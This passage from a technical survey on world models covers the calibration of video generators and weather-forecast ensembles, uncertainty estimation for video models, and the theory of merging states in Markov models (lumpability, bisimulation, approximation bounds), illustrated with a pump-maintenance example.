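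The count of 28 is also a poor measure of how bad the errors are. On the animated peg board, Veo 3.1 had a distance of 0.49 and passed, while Runway Gen-4.5 had a distance of 0.20, close to the noise floor, and failed. The test divides each squared deviation by the expected count, so a few balls in the rare edge bins can outweigh a large surplus in the centre.

Unreadable videos cause a bigger problem for the ranking. From the benchmark's published figures, we can split each summary score into the average of 1 − ρ, which is due to unreadable videos, and the average of ρe, which is due to miscalibration. The last column gives the score that Sadeghi and colleagues calculated after filling in the missing outcomes as favourably as possible.

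| Model | mnTV | From unreadable videos | From miscalibration | Most favourable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeDance-2.0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| WAN-2.7 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

(Parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.) Most of Runway's score, and nearly all of Cosmos3-Super's, comes from broken videos rather than wrong odds. Cosmos3-Super's small miscalibration part doesn't show that it is well calibrated, because scenes with few readable videos hardly contribute to that part. But the table shows that mnTV is a poor way to rank models by calibration. Under the most favourable assumption, Runway would overtake SeeDance-2.0. The finding that all six models are miscalibrated is safer, since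 even Runway's 0.08 lies outside the range for a perfect model.

The scenes are textbook cases, chosen because their odds are known. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that familiarity should help the models, since memorising the statistics of fair dice would improve their scores. They leave to future work the question of whether good calibration on these scenes predicts good calibration on traffic or kitchens. The assumed odds are less certain for the person at the T-junction, because no physical law makes people turn left half the time.

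All the researchers work for Odyssey, a company that builds world models, and none of the six models they tested is Odyssey's. Odyssey has released the images, prompts and analysis code, so others can check the results. The researchers' own checks suggest that unequal settings don't explain the failures. When they regenerated three models' videos at a uniform five seconds, the summary scores changed by at most 0.05. SeeDance-2.0 did no better overall at a higher resolution, though single results can change considerably. Its distance on the lottery scene rose from 0.40 to 0.64.

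### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have checked probabilities against outcomes for far longer, and they get new outcomes every day. They usually produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ in their starting conditions or random draws. If 10 of 50 ensemble members predict a storm, the forecast chance is 20%. One common check is to divide the ensemble's spread by the error of its average forecast. This spread-skill ratio should be close to 1, and a lower value means the forecasts are overconfident. Another check is to rank the real outcome among the ensemble members. If the ensemble is calibrated, every rank is equally common.

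*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Like many video generators, GenCast is a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a sample by refining it repeatedly. It forecasts 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps. The researchers tested it on weather from 2019 against ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was generally calibrated as well as ENS or better, with a spread-skill ratio usually close to 1 and rank histograms that tended to be flat. Its CRPS was significantly better than that of ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

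GenCast also had significantly better Brier skill scores than ENS for extreme heat, cold and wind, including temperatures above the 99.99th percentile. For very low air pressure, some of the improvements weren't significant. Price and colleagues also estimated the value of the forecasts to someone deciding whether to prepare. If preparing for extreme heat the next day costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents, GenCast provided 1.9 times the value of ENS. For tropical cyclones five days ahead, where preparing costs a hundredth of the loss, it provided 2.06 times the value. These measures depend on resolution as well as calibration, so they show that GenCast's forecasts of extremes are more useful than those of ENS, but not that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

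Later systems give a more mixed picture:

- DeepMind's FGN, the successor to GenCast, trains directly on the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, report calibration that is generally similar to that of earlier models or better, and forecasts of extremes that are at least as good.
- *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports a ratio near 1 for its own global model over 2020, although the spread was too small between about 24 and 200 hours ahead. In the same comparison, GenCast's spread was mostly too large.
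- *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes ECMWF's learned ensemble. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, its spread matched its error less well than in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.
- *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) tests HRRRCast, a diffusion model for regional forecasts that include severe storms. Its ten-member ensemble had too little spread for many variables and lead times.

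Even the better weather models have errors in the spread of their forecasts, but none of these reports describes a model that comes close to producing the same outcome in every sample.

### Why weather models do better

The training objective is the explanation with the most support. FGN makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each quantity and compares them with the outcome y. Its loss is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

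The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards disagreement between the two forecasts. For the earlier ball that lands at −1 or +1 with equal probability, a model that always predicts +1 has an average loss of 1, as does one that always predicts 0. A model that picks −1 or +1 at random each time has an average loss of 0.5, the lowest possible. Training with this loss therefore penalizes mode collapse.

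The HRRRCast study compared its diffusion model with one trained on the CRPS, and the CRPS model's spread was much closer to its error. The paper attributes this to the objective, but the two models also generated forecasts by different methods. The diffusion model kept storms sharper and more coherent, which matters for warnings. As in the guidance experiment, there was a trade-off between convincing individual samples and a realistic spread.

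The training objective alone can't explain how well a model is calibrated. GenCast is calibrated without training on the CRPS, and ECMWF's learned ensemble shows that a CRPS-based loss doesn't guarantee better spread than a physics-based ensemble has. Starting conditions also matter. GenCast accounts for uncertainty about the current weather by starting each forecast from a slightly different estimate of it. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) found too little spread in StormCast, an earlier storm model, and suggested varying its starting conditions. But this variation isn't enough by itself. When Price and colleagues varied the starting conditions of GraphCast, which always gives the same forecast from the same start, the ensemble was consistently overconfident.

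None of these studies directly compares weather models with video generators. Decades of consistent records and daily checks probably also help weather models, but nobody has isolated their effect. Weather models may look somewhat better partly because their test is easier. A spread-skill ratio averages over many places and dates, so opposite errors can cancel. The video benchmark avoids this by repeating one situation 32 times.

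### Video models that report their own uncertainty

Another approach is to train a video model to estimate where its output is likely to be wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network called C3 to a model that predicts video of robot arms from their actions. For each small part of the compressed video, C3 estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. Its training loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, either the Brier score or the log score.

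C3's expected calibration error was 0.073 on 83 test recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot data, and 0.100 on 50 runs of a real robot with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds, objects or clutter, or an altered gripper. In several examples, C3 also marked hallucinated objects, such as a carrot, as uncertain.

But C3's confidence was only weakly related to the size of the error. The correlation was −0.15 on DROID, and on another robot dataset it was −0.17, or −0.37 for a version with a fixed threshold. A useful confidence estimate should have a correlation closer to −1. Like the merged pump model, C3 combines low calibration error with weak separation. Most parts of a generated video have small errors, so at a generous threshold even a constant, high confidence could be well calibrated. A rougher method is to generate the same video several times and measure how much the results vary.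 This had a slightly stronger correlation with error (0.42, against −0.36 for C3 in that comparison), but it needs far more computation.

C3's theoretical guarantee holds only if its training finds the best solution and new situations resemble the training data. In practice, *diffusion forcing*, a technique that gives each frame its own noise level, made C3's confidence estimates too low and raised its calibration error to about 0.33. C3 also doesn't change what the video model generates, so even if it flagged a die face as unreliable, the model would still produce the same face.

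*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) presents S-QUBED, a method for estimating the uncertainty of models that generate video from text. A language model turns a vague prompt, such as "a cat doing something", into ten more specific ones, and the video model generates ten videos from each. S-QUBED counts variation among the specific prompts as aleatoric uncertainty, caused by the vague request, and variation among videos from the same specific prompt as epistemic uncertainty, caused by gaps in what the model has learned.

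Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED, a method for estimating uncertainty, on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 by checking whether higher uncertainty went with lower similarity to the real video. This relationship was significant at the 99% level on the Panda-70M dataset, but only at 89.9% on VidGen-1M, short of the usual 95%. The paper calls this calibration, but the test checks only whether S-QUBED ranks videos correctly, not whether any stated probability matches an observed frequency.

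S-QUBED's division of uncertainty also handles random events poorly. Suppose a prompt asks for a die roll without naming a face. A perfect simulator would show different faces in different videos, but S-QUBED would count that variation as ignorance and rate a model that always rolled the same face as more certain.

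## When can states be merged without losing accuracy?

Every usable world model merges some states of its environment. The pump model can ignore the colour of the paint without losing accuracy, but merging a worn bearing with a worn seal would lead to bad repair decisions. The rule that separates harmless merges from harmful ones comes from the theory of *Markov chains*, which are systems where nobody takes actions and the next state depends only on the present one.

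### Lumpability

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell set out the rule in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. Divide the states into *blocks*, each of which will become one state of the smaller model. The chain is *lumpable* if, for any two blocks B and C, every state in B has the same total probability of moving into C. In symbols,

Σ P(s′ | s), summed over all s′ in C, is the same for every s in B.

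Suppose the blocks are "sound", "worn" and "failed", and the operator always runs the pump. A worn bearing stays a worn bearing with probability 0.6 and becomes a worn seal with probability 0.2. A worn seal stays a worn seal with probability 0.6 and becomes a worn bearing with probability 0.2. The probability of moving to each worn state depends on the current fault, but the condition concerns only the total probability of moving to each block. Either fault leaves the pump worn with probability 0.8 and leads to failure with probability 0.2, so a model with three states is exact.

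| Condition now | Sound | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This model gives the right probability for every sequence of the three conditions, over any number of periods.

The same merge fails under "replace bearing", because the pump becomes sound with probability 0.9 if the bearing is bad and 0 if the seal is bad. The earlier merged probability of 0.45 assumed equal numbers of both faults. If 80% of worn pumps had bad bearings, it would be 0.72. When a merge meets the condition, the merged probabilities don't depend on the mix of states inside a block, so if they change from one fleet to another, the merge is not exact.

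A merge can therefore be exact when the model is only used to predict what an observer will see, but wrong when it is used to choose actions, as in the earlier case of the operator who never replaced a bearing.

Some merges work only for certain starting distributions. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (Feret, Koeppl and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes *strong* lumpability, where the merged system is a Markov chain whatever the starting distribution, from *weak* lumpability, where this is true only for some starting distributions. Kemeny and Snell's condition gives strong lumpability.

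Merging sound and worn pumps into "working" is an example of the weak kind. It violates the condition, since a worn pump can fail in the next run and a sound one can't. But suppose a fleet starts out half sound and half worn. After one run, 45% of the pumps are sound, 45% are worn and 10% have failed. The survivors are again half sound and half worn, so 10% of the remaining pumps fail in each later run. A two-state model with a failure probability of 0.1 is therefore always exact for this fleet, although it is wrong about each individual pump. For a fleet of new pumps, the same model predicts that 65% will have failed after ten runs, when the true figure is 41%.

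Repairing some pumps or buying new ones changes the mix, which breaks a weak merge. Weak lumpability is more useful where nobody intervenes. Feret and colleagues apply it to signalling inside cells, where 76 rules about how proteins bind and modify each other generate 2,768 kinds of molecule and 42,956 reactions. They prove that their method, which tracks parts of molecules instead of whole molecules, satisfies weak lumpability.

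### Bisimulation

A model for choosing actions has to meet the block condition for every action separately. If it will also be used to compute values, the merged states must earn the same rewards. *Bisimulation*, an idea from the theory of concurrent computer programs, combines these requirements. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the largest equivalence relation under which s and s′ are related exactly when, for every action a and every block C of related states,

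r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The definition refers to the blocks it defines, but the word "largest" keeps it from being circular by selecting the coarsest division into blocks that meets the condition. Ferns and colleagues report that Givan, Dean and Greig compared several kinds of equivalence for decision processes in 2003 and judged bisimulation the most appropriate. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes that other researchers call bisimulation *model-irrelevance*.

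The blocks can be found by *partition refinement*:

1. Put states in the same block if they earn the same reward under every action.
2. For each block and each action, compare the members' total probabilities of moving into each current block. If they differ, split the block so that only matching states stay together.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing splits.

Suppose, as before, that a working pump earns 1 when it runs and nothing during a replacement, and that a failed pump earns nothing. The first step gives two blocks, {sound, worn bearing, worn seal} and {failed}. Under "run", a sound pump never fails in the next period but a worn one fails with probability 0.2, so "sound" splits off. "Replace bearing" causes no split at this stage, because none of the three conditions can lead to failure under that action.

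In the next round, "sound" is a block of its own, and replacing the bearing moves a pump into it with probability 0.9 or 0, depending on the kind of wear. The two kinds of wear therefore split as well, leaving four blocks of one state each, so no merge of the pump's states is exact for both actions. If "run" were the only action, refinement would have stopped one round earlier, at the three-state model in the table.

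Refinement finds merges where they exist. If the pump's description also records whether it is red or green, and colour affects nothing, its four conditions become eight states. Refinement stops at four blocks, each containing the red and green versions of one condition.

The procedure produces the coarsest valid division because it never separates two states that share a block in some division meeting the conditions. Such states have equal rewards, so they start in the same block. As long as the procedure has kept every block of that valid division whole, each current block is made up of one or more of those valid blocks. Two states in the same valid block have equal probabilities of moving into each valid block, and therefore into each current block, so the next split keeps them together too.

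*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm of this kind, adapted from methods for shrinking automata. The algorithm can work from a description in terms of variables, without listing every state. It also accepts any starting division of the states, so users can add distinctions that rewards don't capture. For example, someone who expects questions about the pump's colour can start with red and green pumps in separate blocks.

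The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states but can still be long. In tests by Ferns and colleagues on small grid worlds, a similarity measure that required the exact blocks took 0.7 seconds to compute for 36 states and 48 minutes for 196. A cruder measure that didn't need the blocks took about two seconds for the 196-state grid.

More fundamentally, bisimulation requires exact equality. If a worn seal led to failure with probability 0.201 instead of 0.2, the two kinds of wear would no longer merge even under "run". Probabilities estimated from a log almost never match exactly, so refinement applied to a learned model may merge nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact merging offers no savings in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. The alternative is to merge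 similar states and bound the resulting error. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003) that finding the smallest such model is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Symmetry and homomorphisms

Bisimulation compares the effects of the same action in two states, so it misses some symmetries. Suppose the operator can also replace the seal, which fixes a worn seal with probability 0.9 and does nothing for a worn bearing. The two faults are then symmetric, but bisimulation does not merge them because "replace bearing" affects them differently.

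Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, solve this by allowing actions to change names from state to state. In their *homomorphism*, a function f assigns each real state s to a state of the smaller model, and a function gₛ assigns each action available in s to an action of the smaller model. If P′ and R′ are the smaller model's transition probabilities and rewards, then

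P′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = P(block of s′ | s, a), and R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a).

For the pump, f maps both kinds of wear to "worn". Replacing a worn bearing and replacing a worn seal both become "replace the bad part", which moves the pump to "sound" with probability 0.9. Replacing the good part becomes a separate action that changes nothing. The three-state model is exact again, now for every action.

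Ravindran and Barto give the example of a grid with its goal in the north-east corner. Moving east from one cell has the same effect as moving north from its mirror image across the diagonal, so the two cells can share a state. A 10-by-10 grid would shrink from 100 states to 55.

They prove that each action's best achievable value is the same in the small model as in the real environment. The proof works backwards from the last period. With one period left, an action's value is its reward, which the definition makes equal throughout each block. Now suppose the values with m periods left are also equal throughout each block. With m + 1 periods left, an action's value is its reward plus the discounted average of those values. This average depends only on the probability of reaching each block, which the definition also makes equal. The values therefore agree for any number of periods.

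An optimal policy for the small model is also optimal for the real environment once its actions are translated back, but the translation depends on the real state. For example, an operator can't carry out the instruction "replace the bad part" without knowing which part is bad. A homomorphism of this kind therefore reduces the work of planning without reducing what the operator has to observe. With a bisimulation, the operator only needs to know which block the pump is in.

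### Merges that preserve less than the full model

Weaker conditions allow more merging. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman arranged the main conditions in a hierarchy, which they summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table gives their results for planning in the merged model and for *Q-learning*, which learns the values of actions by trial and error.

| What the merge preserves | Planning | Q-learning |
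|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between blocks (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under optimal play | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
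| The best action only | May be suboptimal | May be suboptimal |

Merging red and green pumps preserves the full model, so every sequence of conditions keeps the same probability under every policy. The merged model remains exact if the reward changes, as long as the new reward doesn't depend on colour.

Two states can have the same optimal action values but different risks. Suppose the operator can trade in a failed pump for a credit that arrives one period later. The credit is always 10 for brand A, and either 20 or nothing, with equal probability, for brand B. If the brands are otherwise identical, every action has the same optimal value for both, so merging them does no harm to someone who wants the highest expected income. But the chance of receiving nothing is 0 for brand A and 0.5 for brand B, and the merged model can't represent both probabilities. An operator who would go bankrupt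 without a credit of at least 5 therefore needs to know the brand.

*The best action and its value.* Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state consists of a horizontal and a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Another changes the counter and carries a penalty of 1. Neither is ever worth taking. A merge that preserves all optimal action values can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on it. A merge that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If colour and counter have ten possible values each, the first merge reduces the number of states per position from 100 to 10, and the second reduces it to 1.

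Planning remains optimal after either merge. After the second, the model no longer contains the value of changing the colour, which would matter if the task later required a colour change. Q-learning may also not converge after this merge, because the learner keeps a single value estimate for an action whose true value varies, so the estimate depends on which colours it encountered recently.

One kind of merge groups states that share only the same best action. With the original two actions, running is best for both a sound pump and one with a worn seal. Merging the two still gives a correct policy, "replace the bearing if it is worn, otherwise run". But a sound pump is worth 31.0 and a pump with a worn seal 17.4. Suppose the operator can buy a sound pump for 5 or get one with a worn seal for nothing. The merged model predicts the same future for both, so a planner that uses it takes the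 free one, even though the sound pump is worth 8.6 more after subtracting its price. This kind of merge is therefore safe for storing a finished policy but not for working out a new one.

The weaker merges are also harder to find, because a merge based on optimal values or actions requires solving the decision problem first, while bisimulation requires only the model. Walsh and colleagues argue that the extra work can be worthwhile if the merge is reused. Their method solves a sample of related tasks, keeps every variable that mattered in at least one of them and drops the rest in new tasks. If the sample is large, the guarantees in the table also hold for the new tasks. They acknowledge that if the sample is small or a new task is unusual, the method may drop a variable needed for the new task.

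Estimating a new policy's value from logs made under an old one calls for a different condition on merging. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) derives one by running the environment's transitions backwards. This condition ensures that merging preserves the ratios used to reweight logged cases for the new policy. Merging can help the estimate because the two policies tend to differ less in which blocks of merged states they visit than in which individual states.

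### When only observations are available

The methods so far start from a list of the environment's states. Often a learner has only a history of actions and observations, and has to decide which histories to treat alike. The natural rule is *predictive equivalence*. Two histories h and h′ belong together if

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

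for every sequence of future actions and observations, of any length. The same idea for simple automata is behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which researchers have turned into a test of trained models.

The inspection described earlier reports only "sound", "worn" or "failed". Histories in which the pump was sound last period and now shows "worn" can be merged, no matter how long it had been sound before. A history that also includes a failed bearing replacement needs a separate state, because the failed replacement lowers the chance that a new bearing will help from 0.45 to 0.08. A test that compared only the results of running the pump would not detect this difference, since a worn pump fails with probability 0.2 whether or not a replacement has failed.

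Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study how far one can simplify a simulated environment without any agent inside it being able to tell. In their example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards but sees only the colour of the top one. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck. A model that tracks the exact order of the cards needs 13! states, or about 6.2 billion.

Rosas and colleagues propose tracking only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. This is enough to predict the next colour on the first pass through the deck. But moving cards to the back doesn't change their cyclic order, so the colours repeat in the same sequence on the second pass. To predict colours beyond the first pass as well, the model has to store that sequence. There are at most 16,383 sequences of up to 13 colours, so the saving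 is still very large, though smaller than Rosas and colleagues claim.

### The smallest predictive model

Merging each class of equivalent histories into one state gives a model that Rosas and colleagues call the *ε-transducer*. They prove that it is the smallest *predictive* model of what the agent can observe. A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history and planned actions provide.

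Suppose a predictive model is in state s after history h. The state determines the probabilities of everything that follows, and because the model is predictive, these probabilities are the same as those given h. If the model can also be in s after another history h′, the probabilities given h′ are also the same, so h and h′ are equivalent. A predictive model therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories, and the ε-transducer has exactly one per class. Rosas and colleagues also show that merging states by bisimulation turns any predictive model into the ε-transducer.

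A model that isn't predictive can be much smaller than one that is, as the pump example shows. If the operator runs the pump after a failed replacement and it keeps showing "worn", the chance that another new bearing will help rises from 0.08 to 0.27, then 0.36, then 0.40, and approaches 0.45 without ever reaching it. The chance rises because one kind of wear can turn into the other, so the failed repair becomes weaker evidence over time. Each of these histories gives a different chance, so the smallest predictive model has infinitely many states.

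The original table generates exactly the same observations with four states. A simulation based on it picks at random which part wears out, stores that choice and shows the operator only "worn". The stored choice is information about the future that no history contains, so the model isn't predictive. Each state of the predictive model is a different mixture of the same few hidden conditions. The simulation doesn't have to represent these mixtures, because over many runs its random choices produce the hidden conditions in the right proportions.

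Four states is also the minimum for an ordinary simulation of this pump, by a theorem that Rosas and colleagues cite. Each possible sequence of actions and observations has a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the pump could start in. If a model has n states and n of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no model with fewer states can generate the same observations. For the pump, the lists for "sound", "failed", "worn", and "worn" followed by a successful new bearing are linearly independent.

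Bisimulation doesn't always find the smallest generator. Suppose a simulation has a fifth state, "worn, fault undecided", whose future is always an equal mixture of the futures of a bad bearing and a bad seal. Bisimulation keeps this state because the state matches neither fault, but the simulation could do without it by choosing one of the two faults at random with equal probability. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with the requirement that two states assign the same probability to every sequence of observations, and shows that how they relate depends on how much of the state is observable.

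Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary generator. Allowing negative "probabilities" inside the model always makes it possible to reach the minimum number of dimensions. Such a model still gives correct probabilities for observations, but it cannot be run as a simulation because no state can be drawn with a negative probability.

Which model is smallest therefore depends on its use. A simulator only has to produce the right observations, so its state can include facts that those observations don't reveal. An agent has to work out its model's state from what it has seen, which requires a predictive model. For the pump with limited inspections, a predictive model needs infinitely many states, so any agent with a finite memory has to merge some histories whose futures differ slightly.

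## What does imperfect merging cost, and where does it fail?

An exact merge requires all states in a block to have the same probability of moving into each block. In an *approximate* merge, any two states in a block, under the same action, may differ by at most a tolerance e in their probability of moving into any set of blocks. So e limits the total variation distance between the two states' distributions over the next block.

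The pump's exact merge becomes approximate if, under "run", a worn seal stays worn with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6 and fails with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. A worn bearing still fails with probability 0.2, so merging the two faults now gives e = 0.1. If the faults are equally common, the merged model gives every worn pump a 0.25 chance of failing in each period.

| Chance of surviving | Worn bearing | Worn seal | Merged model |
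|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Two runs | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.563 |
| Three runs | 0.474 | 0.379 | 0.422 |

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that if two states are within e of each other in this sense, the probability of any event over the next k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. This has the same form as Lobel and Parr's bound for rollouts. With e = 0.1 and three steps, the bound is 0.271, while the largest real difference between the two faults is 0.11. No smaller general bound is possible, because if one state never fails and another fails with probability e at each step, the chances that they have failed after k steps differ by exactly this amount.

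Bian and Abate apply the result to a simulated holiday resort where tomorrow's rain depends on today's rain and humidity. Humidity can take any value between 0 and 1, and they merge these values into 1,000 bands. The merged model puts the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three at 0.3654, compared with an exact value of 0.3658. This error of about 0.0004 is far below the paper's stated bound of 0.003. However, the paper's own theorem about the width of the bands supports only a bound of 0.006.

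### What a merge can cost in value

Comparing the merged model with the environment one period at a time gives a bound on the loss of value. Abel and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for discounted rewards. The version here covers a task that lasts H periods, with a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Members of a block differ by at most e_R in reward and by at most e in their probabilities of reaching other blocks. The merged model averages over the members, so its reward is within e_R of each member's and its probabilities are within e, whatever weights the average uses.

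Let D(h) be the largest gap between the best achievable value of a real state and that of its block in the merged model, with h periods left. With none left, both values are zero, so D(0) = 0. With h + 1 left, the gap for any action has three possible sources:

1. The immediate rewards differ by at most e_R.
2. Replacing the value of each possible next state with the value of its block changes the average by at most D(h).
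3. The two averages now use the same block values, which lie between 0 and h, but their probabilities differ by at most e. This adds at most eh.

Taking the best action on each side can't widen the gap, so

D(h + 1) ≤ D(h) + e_R + eh, and therefore D(H) ≤ H e_R + e H(H − 1)/2.

The same steps work for any fixed policy that treats the members of a block alike. An operator who follows the merged model's best policy therefore loses at most 2D(H), by the earlier regret argument.

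As in the simulation lemma, the reward-error term in the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, and the transition-error term grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose the changed pump starts with a worn bearing, always runs and earns 1 per period until it fails. Over three periods, the merged model's value is wrong by 0.11, and the bound is 0.3. Over 30 periods, the error is still below 0.4, but the bound is 43.5, which is more than the 30 the pump could earn if it never failed.

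Kandemir and Çelikok's *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses a slightly looser version of this bound and shows that, in the worst case, it can be improved only by a constant factor. The paper also considers an agent that learns while acting on merged states. Over K attempts at a task, the loss due to merging can grow in proportion to K, however much data the agent collects. The loss due to learning grows only with √K, and with the square root of the number of blocks instead of the number of states. A coarse model can therefore do better than a detailed one when data are scarce, but worse after many attempts.

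### A graded distance between states

Instead of fixing a tolerance in advance, one can measure how different two states are. The *bisimulation metric* of Ferns and colleagues does this with the formula

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ],

where W is the Wasserstein distance, with d itself as the distance between states. This circularity does no harm. Starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a single answer, because each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ.

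The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and a small change in the probabilities changes it only slightly. If "run" is the only action and γ is 0.99, a worn bearing and a worn seal are 0.60 apart in the changed pump, while a worn bearing is 4.24 from a failed pump. In the earlier variant where a worn seal failed with probability 0.201 instead of 0.2, exact bisimulation separated the two faults, but the distance between them is about 0.008.

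The distance also limits how much the states' best achievable values can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

A difference in value comes from different immediate rewards or different next states, and the formula counts both. But the metric can be far larger than the difference in value, because it takes the maximum over all actions, including bad ones. Suppose the operator of the changed pump can also replace the bearing, at the cost of one period's income. A sound pump is then worth 26.9 and one with a worn bearing 26.6, but the distance between them is 17.9. Most of this distance comes from comparing what happens if both pumps run, although a sensible operator would never run a pump with a worn bearing.

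The metric is slow to compute. With γ at 0.9, Ferns and colleagues needed 41 seconds for a grid world of 36 states, and the exact computation failed on a grid world of 100 states. Estimating each distribution from ten random samples produced merges of almost the same quality and also worked for 196 states, although that took about 40 minutes. Replacing W with total variation was far faster but gave much worse merges, because total variation counts two next states as completely different even when they behave alike.

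Neural networks can learn similar distances without listing every state. DeepMDP (2019) trains an encoder whose latent states can be used to predict the reward and the next latent state. Deep bisimulation methods train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches a version of the bisimulation metric. Both are meant to ignore details of an image that don't affect the reward, such as a moving background.

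*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) adds this idea to DreamerV3. The training target for the distance between two latent states is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between two sampled next states. Unlike the original metric, this target uses only the current policy's actions and doesn't look for the pairing of possible next states that minimizes their average distance. If the two samples are independent, even two copies of one state can have a positive target distance, because their sampled next states may differ.

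Sun and colleagues report large improvements on simulated robot tasks with distracting backgrounds. Their system also hides parts of the images during training and changes Dreamer's architecture, so the comparison with other methods doesn't measure the benefit of the bisimulation target alone. They acknowledge that the metric depends heavily on an accurate dynamics model. This is a serious limit for detecting bad merges, because if a model already gives the same predictions for two faults, the distance it computes between them will be zero and training will keep them together.

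### When coarse models stay accurate

In the simplest case, a coarse model is accurate because the members of each block behave almost alike under every action anyone will take. It can also be accurate when the members behave quite differently, provided the environment moves among them much faster than between blocks. Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described such systems, called *nearly decomposable*, in 1961.

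A hypothetical pump fails with probability 0.01 per period when it runs cool and 0.03 when it runs hot. A merged model uses 0.02 at either temperature. The table compares a pump whose temperature is redrawn at random every period with one whose temperature never changes.

| Chance of surviving 50 periods | Starts cool | Starts hot | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature redrawn every period | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
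| Temperature never changes | 0.605 | 0.218 | 0.364 |

The one-step differences in failure probability are the same in both rows. In the first row, a pump's starting temperature matters for only one period. After that, every surviving pump is equally likely to be cool or hot, so the mix inside the block stays constant and one failure probability describes it well. In the second row, the hot pumps fail sooner, so the survivors are increasingly cool.

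The general bound doesn't account for this mixing. The merged model is off by 0.01 per period in both cases. Over 50 periods the bound allows an error of 0.39, but the actual error for the pump with rapidly changing temperature is 0.004. This kind of merge stays accurate only while the mixing continues. If a cooling fault kept some pumps permanently hot, the same model would predict their survival badly.

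### Small differences with large long-run effects

Differences that are negligible in one step can determine where a system ends up. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three nearly equivalent states that eventually reach a goal with probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1.

Three makes of pump can show the same pattern. In any period, each has a 0.99 chance of carrying on unchanged. Otherwise, make A is equally likely to fail or be retired intact, make B is always retired intact, and make C always fails. No two makes differ by more than 0.01 in any one-step probability. After ten periods, the chances of failure are still only 0.05 for A, 0 for B and 0.10 for C. Eventually, they are 0.5, 0 and 1, so a short test could support merging the makes even though the merged state would be useless for predicting the final outcome.

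Spork and colleagues present a better bound for such questions, based on work by Haesaert and colleagues in control theory. The chances of eventually reaching the goal differ by at most e times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. For makes A and C, which differ by 0.005 per period and take 100 periods on average to settle, the bound is 0.5, exactly the difference between their chances. Spork and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in general. The bound applies only if the model separates states that can never reach the goal, such as make B, from those that can.

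### Why approximate definitions disagree

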